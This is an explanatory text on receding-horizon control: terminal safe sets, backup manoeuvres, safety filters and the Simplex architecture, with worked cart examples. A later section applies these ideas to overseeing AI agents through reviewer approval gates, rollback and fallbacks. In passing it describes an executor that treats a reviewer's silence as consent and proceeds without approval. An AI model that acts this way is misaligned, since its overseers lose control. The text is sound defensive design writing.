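A team can partly choose its row, because the way it divides the work affects all three columns. MacCormack and colleagues found that projects that spent relatively more on architecture, the design of the main parts and the connections between them, produced better products. A manager at the search company AltaVista said its designers gave up some performance to keep the modules independent, so that changing one would not disturb the others. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 team had little more than the core of the browser at its first integration, and separate teams then added components to it. A team that wants to leave the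 later work open therefore has to do more of the architectural planning at the start.

Some software decisions are still hard to change later, like a building's foundations. In the council's project, the choice of permit identifiers is one of them, because the database, the staff screens and the transferred records all depend on it. A prototype exposed the duplicate permit numbers before any of those existed. The repair would have cost far more if the council had found the duplicates after staff had spent six months entering permits.

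### What the studies say about the length of a commitment

A team that delivers working software can learn from its users after each delivery, so the time between deliveries is the closest thing in these studies to the commitment length m. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change?* divides agile projects into those that delivered more than four times a year and those that delivered less often. The projects that delivered more often had more successes and fewer problems when more than 30 percent of the requirements changed, but delivery frequency made no difference to the success rate when fewer changed. This fits what receding-horizon control would predict, since a new observation is useful only if something unexpected has happened.

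*A survey on the characteristics of projects with success in delivering client benefits* (2016), based on reports from 63 Norwegian software professionals, supports the same link. Agile projects did better than others overall, but those without frequent delivery or flexible scope did worse than average at delivering client benefits. Successful projects also tended to avoid fixed-price contracts. A later survey of 71 Norwegian professionals again linked frequent delivery and flexible scope to client benefits. Planning in short segments is of little use if the contract prevents a team from acting on what it learns.

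By this measure, the council's three-month waves are too long for a project whose requirements keep changing, since four deliveries a year fall into the slower group. But the council only reviews a plan at the end of each wave, while the projects in the survey gave users working software. Reviewing documents monthly would shorten the council's commitment without giving it the information that the frequent deliverers had.

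Four deliveries a year is also a coarse dividing line. The survey groups teams that deliver every two months with teams that deliver every day, so it can't show where delivering more often stops helping. It doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of factors that likely accompany it either, such as a client who takes a close interest in the work.

None of the studies varies the horizon N independently of m. Serrador and Pinto's finding that agile teams often plan as much at the start as other teams suggests that a long outlook and short commitments can go together, but a questionnaire can't show how far ahead those teams planned in detail. Separating the effects of N and m would take an experiment in which researchers set both values and give many planners the same task. Few sponsors would pay to repeat a real project that many times, but researchers can run such experiments with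 robots and AI agents.

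## What stops a series of safe plans from ending in a dead end?

A planner can check every plan against every constraint and still reach a state from which no admissible plan exists. Each check covers only the next N steps, so a violation further off may already be unavoidable by the time the planner detects it. Engineers prevent this by adding a constraint to the optimization problem that requires each plan to end in a terminal safe set.

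### A cart that can't stop in time

The cart's state has two parts, its position x and its speed v. In each step it moves by its current speed, and the controller may change the speed for the following step by at most 1:

```
x+ = x + v
v+ = v + u        with u = −1, 0 or 1
constraint:       x ≤ 10
```

The controller plans two steps ahead, chooses the plan that takes the cart furthest, and carries out the first action, so N is 2 and m is 1. The cart starts at rest at position 0.

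| State (x, v) | Next two positions in the best plan | First action |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 3 | +1 |
| (1, 2) | 3, 6 | +1 |
| (3, 3) | 6, 10 | +1 |
| (6, 4) | 10, then at least 13 | no admissible plan |

The first four plans all respect the limit. From (6, 4), the cart will be at 10 after one step whatever the controller does. Its speed will then be at least 3, so the next step takes it to at least 13.

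The choice that led to the dead end came one step earlier, at (3, 3). The plan chosen there ends at exactly 10, which is within the limit, but the cart would arrive with a speed of at least 3, and nothing in the problem ruled out or penalized that speed. This kind of failure can also happen without a reward for progress. *Recursive feasibility*, a course page on receding-horizon control, gives an example with a very similar system and an ordinary quadratic cost, in which the controller runs out of plans because the limits on its actions are too tight.

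The cart's controller lacks recursive feasibility. Grüne's *Nominal Model Predictive Control* defines this property using a set of states. An admissible plan must exist from every state in the set, and the first action of the controller's best plan must always lead to another state in the set. A system that starts in such a set always has an admissible plan. For this controller, no such set contains (0, 0), because its choices lead from there to (6, 4).

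### The stopping distance

The cart can stay within the limit for ever if it can stop in time. When it brakes as hard as it can, it covers v in the next step, then v − 1, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. These distances add up to v(v+1)/2, so the cart can stop in time if

```
x + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10.
```

The left side of the inequality is the position where the cart would come to rest. For a cart that is standing still or moving forwards, the states that satisfy the inequality form a terminal safe set. The cart stays inside this set if it brakes by 1 while moving and then stands still.

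Now the controller solves the same problem again, with the extra requirement that every two-step plan must end in this set.

| State (x, v) | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 9 |
| (6, 2) | 9 |
| (8, 1) | 9 |
| (9, 1) | 10 |
| (10, 0) | 10 |

The controller still looks only two steps ahead, and the two runs are the same up to (3, 3). There, accelerating would move the stopping point to 16 and keeping the same speed would move it to 12, so the controller brakes. It brakes again at (6, 2), coasts for one step at (8, 1) because one unit of track is left over, and stops at 10.

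### Why a new plan always exists

The argument for the cart works for any system with a suitable terminal safe set. We write r for the rule that keeps the system inside that set.

```
old plan:        u(0), u(1), ..., u(N−1)       ends at x(N), inside the set
carry out:       u(0)                          the system is now at x(1)
new plan:        u(1), ..., u(N−1), r(x(N))    ends one step later
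```

1. After the first action the system is at x(1), where the old plan predicted it would be, provided there was no disturbance.
2. The actions u(1) to u(N−1) lead through the states the old plan predicted. They broke no constraint in that plan, so they break none now.
3. That leaves the new plan one action short. Since x(N) is in the set, the rule supplies a permitted action there.
4. This action leads to another state in the set.
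5. The new sequence therefore has N actions, breaks no constraint and ends in the set, so it is an admissible plan.

The same argument then applies at every later replanning. If the controller carries out m actions before it replans, it drops those m from the front of the plan and appends m at the end.

At (3, 3) the cart's plan is to brake twice, ending at (8, 1). The first braking step takes it to (6, 2). Dropping that step and adding one more step of the rule gives another plan to brake twice, ending at (9, 0). The controller finds a better plan, to brake once and then coast, ending at (9, 1). The plan ending at (9, 0) only had to show that the controller would have at least one plan available.

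Rawlings and colleagues describe controllers that start each calculation from the shifted plan and improve it if time allows. If the optimizer doesn't improve it, the controller carries it out unchanged. The controller can therefore stay within the constraints without finding the best plan, which helps when it has little time to compute.

### Conditions on the set

Cannon calls the shifted plan the "tail" and gives two conditions on the set that are together necessary and sufficient for the tail to be admissible whenever the previous plan was.

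The first condition is that every state in the set, and the action the rule takes there, satisfies the constraints. The third line of the argument depends on this. Suppose an engineer had defined the cart's set too broadly, allowing stopping points of up to 12. Braking would keep the cart inside that set, but the set includes the state (12, 0), which is beyond the limit.

The second condition, which the fourth line depends on, is invariance, meaning that the rule never takes the system out of the set. The set of all states with x at most 10, at any speed, meets the first condition but not the second, since a cart at (10, 3) starts inside it but will be at x = 13 one step later. The first controller in effect used this set.

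The stopping-distance set meets both conditions. The cart's position is never beyond its stopping point, which is at most 10. Braking doesn't change the stopping point, because x + v + (v−1)v/2 equals x + v(v+1)/2.

Grüne requires only that some permitted action from each state in the set leads back into the set, which is slightly weaker than requiring a particular rule. A set with this property is called "viable". The controller never has to follow the rule as long as its optimizer finds something better.

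The first line of the argument also assumes no disturbance. If a gust adds 1 to the cart's speed on the way to (8, 1), the cart arrives at (8, 2) with a stopping point of 11, and no safe plan exists. Rawlings and colleagues warn that outside disturbances, errors in the model and errors in estimating the state can destroy recursive feasibility. *Once upon a time step* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility that account for the disturbances and model errors of a single step. Its method requires only that a permitted action exists at the next step. How much error a controller can tolerate is a larger question. So is whether it ever reaches its goal, because a cart that stays at 0 forever is also recursively feasible.

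### What the condition costs

A requirement on the end of the plan reduces the number of states from which a plan exists, but sometimes this loses nothing. From (5, 3), for example, the first controller has an admissible two-step plan, through 8 and 10, and the second has none. But the cart can't stop before 11 from (5, 3), and the first controller will run out of plans one step later, at (8, 2).

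If the terminal set is smaller than necessary, the controller also has no plan from some safe states. Suppose the engineers don't trust the braking formula and require every plan to end with the cart at rest. This is the simplest kind of terminal set, because a cart at rest can always stay at rest. With N = 2, the controller has no plan from (3, 3), because the cart could stop at 9 but not within two steps. Starting from rest, the cart never goes faster than 1, because it couldn't reach a higher speed and then stop within the plan. It takes 11 steps to reach 10, compared with 7 with the larger set.

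Cannon lists two ways to get the lost states back, a longer horizon and a larger set. With N = 4 and the same cautious set, the cart again reaches 10 in 7 steps, provided the controller breaks ties in favour of moving early. A longer horizon requires more computation each time the controller replans, whereas an engineer can work out a larger set once in advance. Cannon therefore looks for the largest set on which a given rule respects the constraints for ever.

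For a linear system under a rule that brings it to rest, checking a finite number of steps is enough to show that the actions will always respect the limits, because they eventually become too small to reach them. In Cannon's example, which has two state variables and a limit on the action, if the rule's first five actions from a state respect the limit, all later ones do too. Solving a short series of linear optimization problems shows how many steps to check. For nonlinear systems the calculation can be very hard, and engineers often leave out the terminal set.

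### The dispute over terminal constraints

Rawlings and colleagues devote a section of their textbook to whether a terminal constraint is necessary. The main argument against one is that it limits the state, and the optimization problem is easier to solve when only the actions are limited.

The textbook uses a result from a defence of terminal constraints that David Mayne, who co-wrote the textbook, published in 2013. The result concerns "nested" feasible sets, meaning that every state with an admissible plan of N − 1 steps also has one of N steps. Nesting ensures recursive feasibility, because after the first step of an N-step plan the remaining N − 1 steps are still admissible, so the new state also has an N-step plan. Mayne showed that nesting requires a terminal constraint whose set is invariant in the sense above. The first cart controller has no such constraint, and at (6, 4) the cart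 has an admissible plan of one step, to position 10, but none of two steps.

Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, agree that simply deleting the terminal constraint can lose feasibility, but they show when a controller can do without it. Suppose the terminal set contains the states whose terminal cost is at most α, and every step outside the set costs more than d. They prove that if the best N-step plan ends outside the set, it was outside the set at every step, so it must cost more than N × d + α. The best plan therefore ends inside the set whenever it costs no more than this, even without the constraint. With N = 10, d = 1 and α = 5, this covers any starting state whose best plan costs 15 or less.

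Multiplying the terminal cost by a large factor widens this region until it covers practically every state from which the constrained controller would have a plan. It also worsens performance, because the inflated terminal cost is a poorer estimate of the cost after the horizon. Limon and colleagues suggest reducing the factor as the system approaches its target. Rawlings and colleagues call the condition on the starting state an "implicit terminal constraint", which seems right, since the guarantee still depends on the terminal set.

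Another approach is to look far enough ahead. If the cart had a top speed of V, a horizon of V + 1 steps would protect it without a terminal set. After the first step, V steps would remain in the plan, which is enough for a full stop, so any first step that made a violation unavoidable would lead to a violation within the plan. More generally, Grüne describes a result for controllers whose cost penalizes distance from a target. It assumes that a viable region exists around the target, but the engineer doesn't need to know where it is. The set of starting states from which the controller can always find a plan then grows without bound as the horizon N increases.

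Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann's *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* proves a similar result for nonlinear systems that the controller can steer well enough near the target. For any ceiling on the cost of reaching the target, a sufficiently long horizon makes the controller succeed from every state whose cost is below that ceiling. Their *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* shows that, for linear systems, a long enough horizon works throughout any closed and bounded region strictly inside the set of states from which the system can respect the constraints forever.

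It can be hard to know how long a horizon is long enough. With the limit at 10, a cart controller that looks three steps ahead and has no terminal set never runs out of plans. With the limit at 100, the same controller reaches a speed of 11 at position 55, where it can't stop before 121, and it runs out of plans at position 78. An engineer who had tested it only on the short track would have thought it safe. The necessary horizon is easy to work out for a system as simple as the cart, but for a complicated one the theorems may show only that some horizon is enough. Where breaking a constraint does serious harm, an explicit terminal set is the safer choice, even if it makes the controller more cautious than necessary.

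### Testing an existing controller

Verifying recursive feasibility after a controller is designed is harder than building it in. Simulations from thousands of starting states can find one that leads to a dead end, but they can't prove that there is none. A systematic search has to look for a state where the controller has a plan but will have none after acting on it. This is difficult because the controller's action at each candidate state is itself the solution of an optimization problem.

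Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) approaches the test with bilevel programming, a technique for problems in which one optimization contains another. Such problems are hard to solve in general. The region a test has to map can also be very irregular in shape, even if the system and its constraints are simple. With a terminal set, an engineer can skip the search and check only the two conditions on the set, without examining the controller's choices elsewhere.

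### What a segment leaves behind

At (3, 3) the controller can accelerate or brake. Either way, the cart moves from 3 to 6 within the limit during the next segment, but it ends at speed 4 if it accelerates and speed 2 if it brakes. A reviewer who judged only what happens during each segment would have no reason to reject accelerating, and might prefer it because its plan gets further. To tell the two apart, the reviewer has to ask whether a known rule could keep the cart within its limits from the state where the segment ends.

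The software agent that moves a company's records to a new database can run into the same problem. Suppose its next segment converts the customer numbers in the old database to the new format. The conversion loses no records and passes every check, but the old software can't read the new numbers, and the new software can't run until the agent has moved the orders as well. If the reviewer refuses the segment that moves the orders, the company can't serve its customers. Copying the customer records to the new database and leaving the old one unchanged would achieve less, but the company could keep working however long the reviewer takes.

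Reapproval also weakens the argument for recursive feasibility. The terminal set applies at the end of the plan, N steps away, not at the end of the segment. In the cautious version with N = 4, every plan ends with the cart at rest, but after three steps the cart is at (3, 3) and moving fast. It is safe there only because the controller can finish its old plan and brake. In an execute-then-reapprove cycle, nobody has approved the rest of the old plan, so the argument fails at its second line. Either each segment must end in a state that the executor can hold without further approval, or the executor needs advance permission for the steps that lead to one.

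## What fallback must every executed segment carry?

Every segment needs a backup manoeuvre, a sequence of actions that leads from the end of the segment to a safe state without any new plan or approval. The executor has to find it before the segment starts. If the next attempt at planning fails, the executor carries out the backup. For the cart, an engineer who knows the track can work out all the safe states in advance. An aircraft that discovers obstacles as it flies doesn't have that information in advance, so its planner has to look for a safe state each time it plans.

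### Flight paths that end in a circle

Schouwenaars, How and Feron (2004), in *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, simulated a small aircraft that detected obstacles only within 30 metres. It flew at 2 to 4 metres per second, turned by at most 30 degrees per second, and planned six one-second steps ahead. In an open corridor it reached its goal in 28 seconds. When they blocked the corridor, the aircraft flew into the resulting pocket, and after 17 seconds it had no admissible plan and crashed. It couldn't stop because it needed a minimum speed to stay airborne, and at full speed its tightest turn had a radius of about 7.6 metres, too wide for the pocket.

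The researchers then required every plan to end in a circle, to the left or the right, that touches no obstacle and lies wholly within the area the aircraft can see. The aircraft can fly round such a circle indefinitely. With this rule, the aircraft avoided the pocket, took another route and reached the goal in 33 seconds. In a wider pocket, it flew in, found no way through and circled there. It didn't reach its goal, but it had time to work out a way back.

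The planner optimised only the first three steps of the path and used the other three to check that the aircraft could still reach a circle. This saved computing time and let the aircraft fly fast at the third step if it could still slow down or turn afterwards. The planner checked each circle by testing points on it. A thin obstacle could fit between two of these points, so the paper gives a formula for the minimum number needed. For a circle with a radius of 7.6 metres and an obstacle 5 metres wide, the formula requires 10 points.

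Almost all the calculations finished within the one-second step. If one runs out of time without a usable result, the aircraft can fly the rest of its previous plan, which ends in a circle. This assumes that obstacles stay where they are and that the aircraft can correct for small pushes along the way.

### Emergency paths for cars

In traffic, the obstacles move. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a program that checks the intended path of a self-driving car, whatever software planned it:

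1. Predict every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
2. Find the last moment at which the car could leave the intended path and still avoid a collision, called the time-to-react.
3. Plan an emergency path from that moment to a state in which the car can remain safe, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
4. If both parts exist, let the car drive the intended path up to that moment, with the emergency path attached.
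5. If not, keep the car on the path it verified last, including its emergency part.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In every later cycle it has either a newly verified path or the previous one, and both end safely. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car can return to normal driving as soon as a new path passes the check.

Pek and Althoff report that their BMW stayed safe in all 127 test drives. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swung from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle. The program let it continue for 7 seconds, and the car then followed the emergency path and stopped directly in front of the dummy.

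A safety system that constantly intervenes would be useless, so the researchers also replayed four recorded drives by a person on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in commuter traffic. In the drive with the most interventions, the program failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64 percent. About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following another car too closely. The unjustified ones came mainly from right-of-way rules missing from the program, and the longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. Each check took about 36 milliseconds.

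The replays can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the braking. The proof also covers only legal behaviour by others. A truck that swerves across the centre line can still hit the car, though the car's maker could then show that the truck's driver broke the rules.

### A filter for proposed actions

The predictive safety filter applies the same idea to single actions. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and will therefore sometimes propose dangerous actions. At each step the filter receives a proposed action and solves this problem:

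```
choose        u(0), u(1), ..., u(N−1)

to minimize   the distance between u(0) and the proposed action

subject to    x(0) = x
              x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))      for k = 0, ..., N−1
              x(k) in X and u(k) in U     for k = 0, ..., N−1
              (x(k), u(k)) in Z           for k = 0, ..., N−1
              x(N) in Xf
```

Z is the set of states and actions for which the model is reliable. The cost function contains no goal and concerns only the first action. The other N − 1 actions are the backup. If a safe plan can start with the proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the nearest action that can start a safe plan. The proposed action could also come from a person, such as a student driver.

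Suppose the cart's controller always proposes to accelerate, and the filter requires a four-step plan that ends at rest at or before position 10.

| State (x, v) | Proposed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 2) | +1 | +1 |
| (3, 3) | +1 | −1 |
| (6, 2) | +1 | −1 |
| (8, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| (9, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| (10, 0) | +1 | 0 |

The filter lets the first three proposals through and changes every later one. Suppose its computer crashes at (3, 3). The plan made at (1, 2) was to accelerate once and then brake three times, so three braking steps remain. They bring the cart to rest at 9.

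Wabersich and Zeilinger build this fallback into their safety filter. When the filter finds no plan of N steps, it looks for one of N − 1 steps. If the model is right, such a plan exists, because the rest of the last plan is one. If the filter again finds no N-step plan at the next time step, it looks for one of N − 2 steps, and so on until the system reaches the terminal safe set, where a known rule takes over. The filter needs these shorter plans because the terminal set doesn't have to be invariant. The rule must keep the system within the constraints, but it may let the system leave the set.

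They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging, where the rule was to apply no force. Even near the top, the filter therefore needed a plan for returning the pendulum to that set. After eight attempts, 30 seconds in all, the pendulum stood upright and had broken no constraint. The same learning program broke constraints without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

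To allow for an imperfect model, the filter plans with tighter limits than the real limits, and the margin grows with each step ahead. In the pendulum test, the margin was 2 percent after one step and 38 percent after twenty. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the model's errors are small enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and leads the system back to states where the filter works again.

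### A simple controller behind a complex one

The filter has to plan a new backup at every step, whereas the older Simplex architecture keeps a permanent one, a simple controller that engineers understand well. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it because factory operators were afraid to update their software (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). In one of their examples, the technician who wrote a plant's control code had left, the last attempt to change it had shut the process down, and the line manager refused to install an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant.

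*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a fast controller that nobody can fully verify, a verified controller that keeps the system safe but may be slow, and a decision module. The module switches to the verified controller when the fast one's actions may lead to danger, and switches back when the system is safe and stable.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps moving its base. Audience members could insert any bug into the control software while it ran, and the researchers said these changes could improve control but never worsen it. In a version with three computers, the other two replace a faulty leader within two sampling periods of when the fault first becomes detectable. If the computers measure every 50 milliseconds, the faulty one can keep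 control for up to 100 milliseconds after that point. So the switch must happen while the safe controller can still recover from whatever the faulty one does in that time.

Unlike the filter, Simplex requires knowing in advance which states the simple controller can recover from, but it lets engineers replace the complex part freely. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, describes this freedom as the promise of the whole approach. The safety argument should depend only on the gate that checks the actions, so that engineers can retrain or swap the planner without repeating the argument. The paper also states that a widely used way of certifying such gates breaks this promise. For instance, a gate tested only against one planner's proposals may miss the next planner's mistakes.

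### Rollback in AI agents

No equations predict what a language-model agent's next email will do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the use of Simplex for such agents as an open question because they fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols, not through broken hardware or explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models' advice in industry, borrows the separation between an untrusted proposer and an independent judge but does not claim the formal guarantees.

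Most agent designs use rollback, which means returning to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context from what the agent has changed in the world. Software can always restore the context by cutting off the latest part, but it can restore the world only if the agent's actions allow it. The paper classifies actions by their effect. Reading a file changes nothing, renaming a file can be exactly reversed, and sending an email can't be undone.

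*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool for when it is repeating itself or finds that an assumption was wrong. Such a tool can help an agent finish long tasks, but it is a weak safety backup because the agent decides when to use it, and the agent may be the part that has failed. In Simplex, the switch to the backup is outside the untrusted controller.

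Another approach is to undo each step with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of the executed actions. *POLAR* objects that people can audit these rollbacks only afterward. This is a serious weakness for approval, since a reviewer can't judge a fallback that nobody has written down yet.

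*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) avoids much of the need to undo actions. The agent makes its reversible changes in a shadow copy, and actions that affect the outside world wait in an outbox until the system has checked the whole sequence. If the sequence isn't approved, the system can discard the copy and the outbox without affecting anyone outside. This works less well when a later step depends on a reply from outside. For example, an agent that has to order a part before it can schedule a repair can't leave the order in the outbox.

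### When the backup itself causes trouble

A safe state is safe only for a limited time. An aircraft in a loiter circle will run out of fuel, so if finding a new plan could take longer than the fuel lasts, the backup has to end in a landing.

Stopping a database migration halfway can do more harm than finishing it. The closest precedent in these sources is Sha and colleagues' procedure for replacing control software. The new software runs alongside the old and receives the same inputs, but its output has no effect until it settles. The system then switches to the new software and goes back to the old if the switch fails. An agent moving a company's records could similarly copy the customers and orders to a new database and send each new order to both databases while staff keep using the old one. Before the switch, the fallback is to abandon the copy. After the switch, the company can still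 go back as long as the old database keeps receiving new orders. Deleting the old database removes this fallback, so the deletion needs its own approval.

Backups can also expire. If the agent saves a copy of the orders at nine and restores it at noon, it erases three hours of orders. Pek and Althoff's emergency paths last longer because they allow for everything other drivers may legally do. A path that allowed only for the most likely behaviour would become useless as soon as someone changed lanes unexpectedly. An executor therefore has to keep checking its backup during a segment and switch to it while it still works.

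Two aircraft in the same pocket may both plan to circle in the one free space. Each plan is safe alone, but together they lead to a collision. An aircraft can reserve its circle before it starts a segment and release it only when it has another. Or it can treat every place that others could legally reach as taken, as Pek and Althoff's car does. Reservations waste less space, but they depend on messages getting through. Sharing a fallback is especially dangerous when one event triggers all the backups. If ten agents count on the same standby server and their only reviewer goes offline, all ten will need it at once.

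### What happens when approval doesn't arrive

*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* uses the term persistent feasibility for the requirement that a robot always has a new path before it finishes the old one. In an execute-then-reapprove cycle, the new path must also have its approval by then:

```
before the segment ends:   if the next segment and its backup are approved, carry on
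otherwise:                 carry out the backup already approved
```

The executor runs the same fallback whenever approval is missing, whether the reviewer refused, fell asleep or sent an answer that got lost. If the executor treated silence as consent, it would start the next segment whenever the connection broke.

Suppose a drone inspects a power line in segments of 60 seconds. Planning a segment takes 5 seconds and the reviewer usually needs 20 to approve it, so the drone has to start planning the next segment by second 35. If it has no answer at second 60, it flies to a landing spot. An approval that arrives at second 70 is useless because it covers a path from a point the drone has already left. The drone has to make a new plan from its current position and ask again.

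The reviewer has to approve the segment and its backup together, since nobody may be there to approve the backup later. An order to stop in the middle of a segment is harder to obey than a refusal at its end. If the backup starts only at the end, the safe response may be to finish the segment and then carry out the backup. To be able to stop the work sooner, the reviewer has to ask for shorter segments or for backups that start at several points along the way.

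A refusal must also leave the executor able to carry out its fallback. If the company cancels the agent's database password as soon as a reviewer says no, the agent can't undo its last step. Either the password must stay valid for the fallback, or a separate trusted program must carry out the fallback with its own password.

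## When does constant replanning reach its goal, and how much error does it tolerate?

A controller that replans constantly is sure to reach its goal if each plan ends with a terminal cost that does not understate the cost of what comes later. Neither recursive feasibility nor choosing the best plan every time ensures this on its own. The result assumes a perfect model. With errors, some controllers end up close to the goal, and a few fail completely however small the errors are.

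### Optimal plans that go nowhere

Take a system with one number as its state and a target of zero:

```
x+ = 2x + u        cost of each step: x² + u²
```

Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The action u has no limits, and for now there is no terminal cost.

The controller works backwards. Suppose the best plan for the remaining steps costs p·x² from whatever state x comes next. Then the controller has to choose u to minimize x² + u² + p(2x + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives:

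```
best action:         u = −2p/(1 + p) · x
next state:          2/(1 + p) · x
cost of the plan:    (1 + 4p/(1 + p)) · x²
```

With N = 1, no steps remain after the first, so p = 0 and the plan's cost is x². The coefficient of x² in each plan's cost is the value of p for the next N, so p = 1 for N = 2. That plan's cost is 3x², so p = 3 for N = 3, and so on.

| N | p | First action | Next state | Cost of the best plan |
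|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2x | x² |
| 2 | 1 | −x | x | 3x² |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4x² |
| 4 | 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.2x² |

A controller that plans one step ahead never acts, because an action adds cost now and its benefit comes after the plan ends. With N = 2, the best plan from 10 is to apply −10, which keeps the state at 10, and then to do nothing. The planned cost is 200 for the first step and 100 for the second. But the controller replans before the second step, and the new plan starts with −10 again, so the state stays at 10 forever, at a cost of 200 per step.

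With N = 3, the best plan from 8 is 8, 4, 4, 8, which ends where it started. The controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so the actual states are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. Plans that end badly can still produce a good path, and a single plan doesn't show which horizons work here.

### What the terminal cost has to do

The controller goes wrong because it treats everything after the horizon as free. The cost of the best plan with no end at all is p·x² for the value of p that another step leaves unchanged:

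```
p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p),   so   p² − 4p − 1 = 0,   so   p = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236
```

With a terminal cost of 4.236x², a controller that plans one step ahead (N = 1) multiplies the state by 2/5.236 = 0.38 at every step. It performs better than the four-step controller without a terminal cost and exactly as well as one with an infinite horizon.

Engineers can rarely calculate the cost of the endless future exactly, but an overestimate is enough. The standard condition, which Rawlings and colleagues make their basic stability assumption, applies to every state in the terminal safe set. From each one, some permitted action must lead to another state in the set and satisfy

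```
Vf(next state) + cost of the step ≤ Vf(state).
```

This means the terminal cost at a state must be at least the total cost of following the known rule from there.

A terminal cost of 5x² meets the condition. The rule u = −5x/3 reduces the state to a third of its value at each step. From x = 9, the stage cost is 81 + 225 = 306, while the terminal cost falls by 360, from 405 to 45. A terminal cost of 3x² fails, because the stage cost plus the next terminal cost is at least 4x² whatever the action. But a one-step controller with that terminal cost still halves the state at every step, like the three-step controller in the table, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

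Requiring every plan to end exactly at the target also satisfies the condition, with a terminal cost of zero, because a system at rest at its target incurs no further cost.

For nonlinear systems, Rawlings and colleagues use a linear approximation near the target. They calculate a terminal cost for the approximation, increase it somewhat, and then shrink the terminal set until the increase covers the approximation error. Suppose the true system is x+ = 2x + u + 0.1x². The rule u = −5x/3 now takes x to x/3 + 0.1x², and a terminal cost of 5x² still meets the condition for states between −1.6 and 1.6, but not at 1.7. Plans therefore have to end within 1.6 of the target, although they may start much further away.

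### Why each new plan costs less

The proof adds up the cost of the shifted plan used to show recursive feasibility. That plan drops the step just carried out and appends one step of the known rule.

```
old plan:       cost of step 0  +  steps 1 to N−1  +  Vf(x(N))
shifted plan:                      steps 1 to N−1  +  cost of the rule's step  +  Vf(x(N+1))
```

1. The two plans share the costs of steps 1 to N−1.
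2. By the condition on the terminal cost, the last two terms of the shifted plan add up to at most Vf(x(N)).
3. The shifted plan therefore costs at most the old plan minus the cost of step 0.
4. The best new plan costs no more than the shifted one, because the controller could have chosen that.

So the cost of the best plan, called the value, falls at each replanning by at least the cost of the step just taken. With N = 1 and a terminal cost of 5x², the best plan from 9 applies −15 and costs 81 + 225 + 45 = 351. The step itself costs 81 + 225 = 306 and leads to 3, where the best plan costs 39, so the value falls by 312.

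The value can therefore serve as a measure of progress. Control theorists call such a measure a Lyapunov function, and Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy in a mechanical system, which friction drains until the system comes to rest. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be large when the state is far from the target, so that a small value means the state is close.
- It must be small when the state is close to the target, so that a system that starts close can't wander far before it settles.
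- It must fall at every step by an amount that depends on the distance from the target and is zero only there.

Together these give stability. They also bound the rate of convergence, since a value that falls by at least a fixed share at every step shrinks exponentially. In the example, the value is 4.33x² and the stage cost is at least x², so the value must fall by at least 23 percent at each step, and it actually falls by 89 percent.

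The argument also bounds the total cost. If the value falls at each step by at least the cost of that step, the total can't exceed the cost of the first plan. Starting from 9, the one-step controller's total cost is about 344, and the cost of its first plan was 351.

In the town council's permit system, the expected cost of finishing fell with each wave, but by less than the council paid. At month 0, that expected cost was $1.2 million. By month 3 the council had paid $260,000, but the expected cost had fallen by only $210,000. In the next wave it paid $420,000 and the expected cost fell by $320,000. The project was moving towards completion, but the difference between what the council paid and the fall in expected cost was an overrun. Part of the overrun came from surprises such as the security audit, and part from an outline that underestimated the cost of the later waves.

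The measure can also miss a growing state if the cost function leaves the state out. If the cost of each step were u² alone, every optimal plan would be to do nothing, and the state would keep doubling while the value stayed at zero. Rawlings and colleagues cover costs that leave out part of the state, but only where the omitted part dies away by itself once the actions and the part included in the cost do.

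### Plans that are good enough

Step 4 of the proof only needs a new plan that costs no more than the shifted one, so the new plan doesn't have to be the best. This matters because a nonlinear problem can have many local optima, and a program with a fraction of a second to search usually can't tell whether it has found the best one. *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) gives mild conditions under which controllers that don't find the best plan are still stable.

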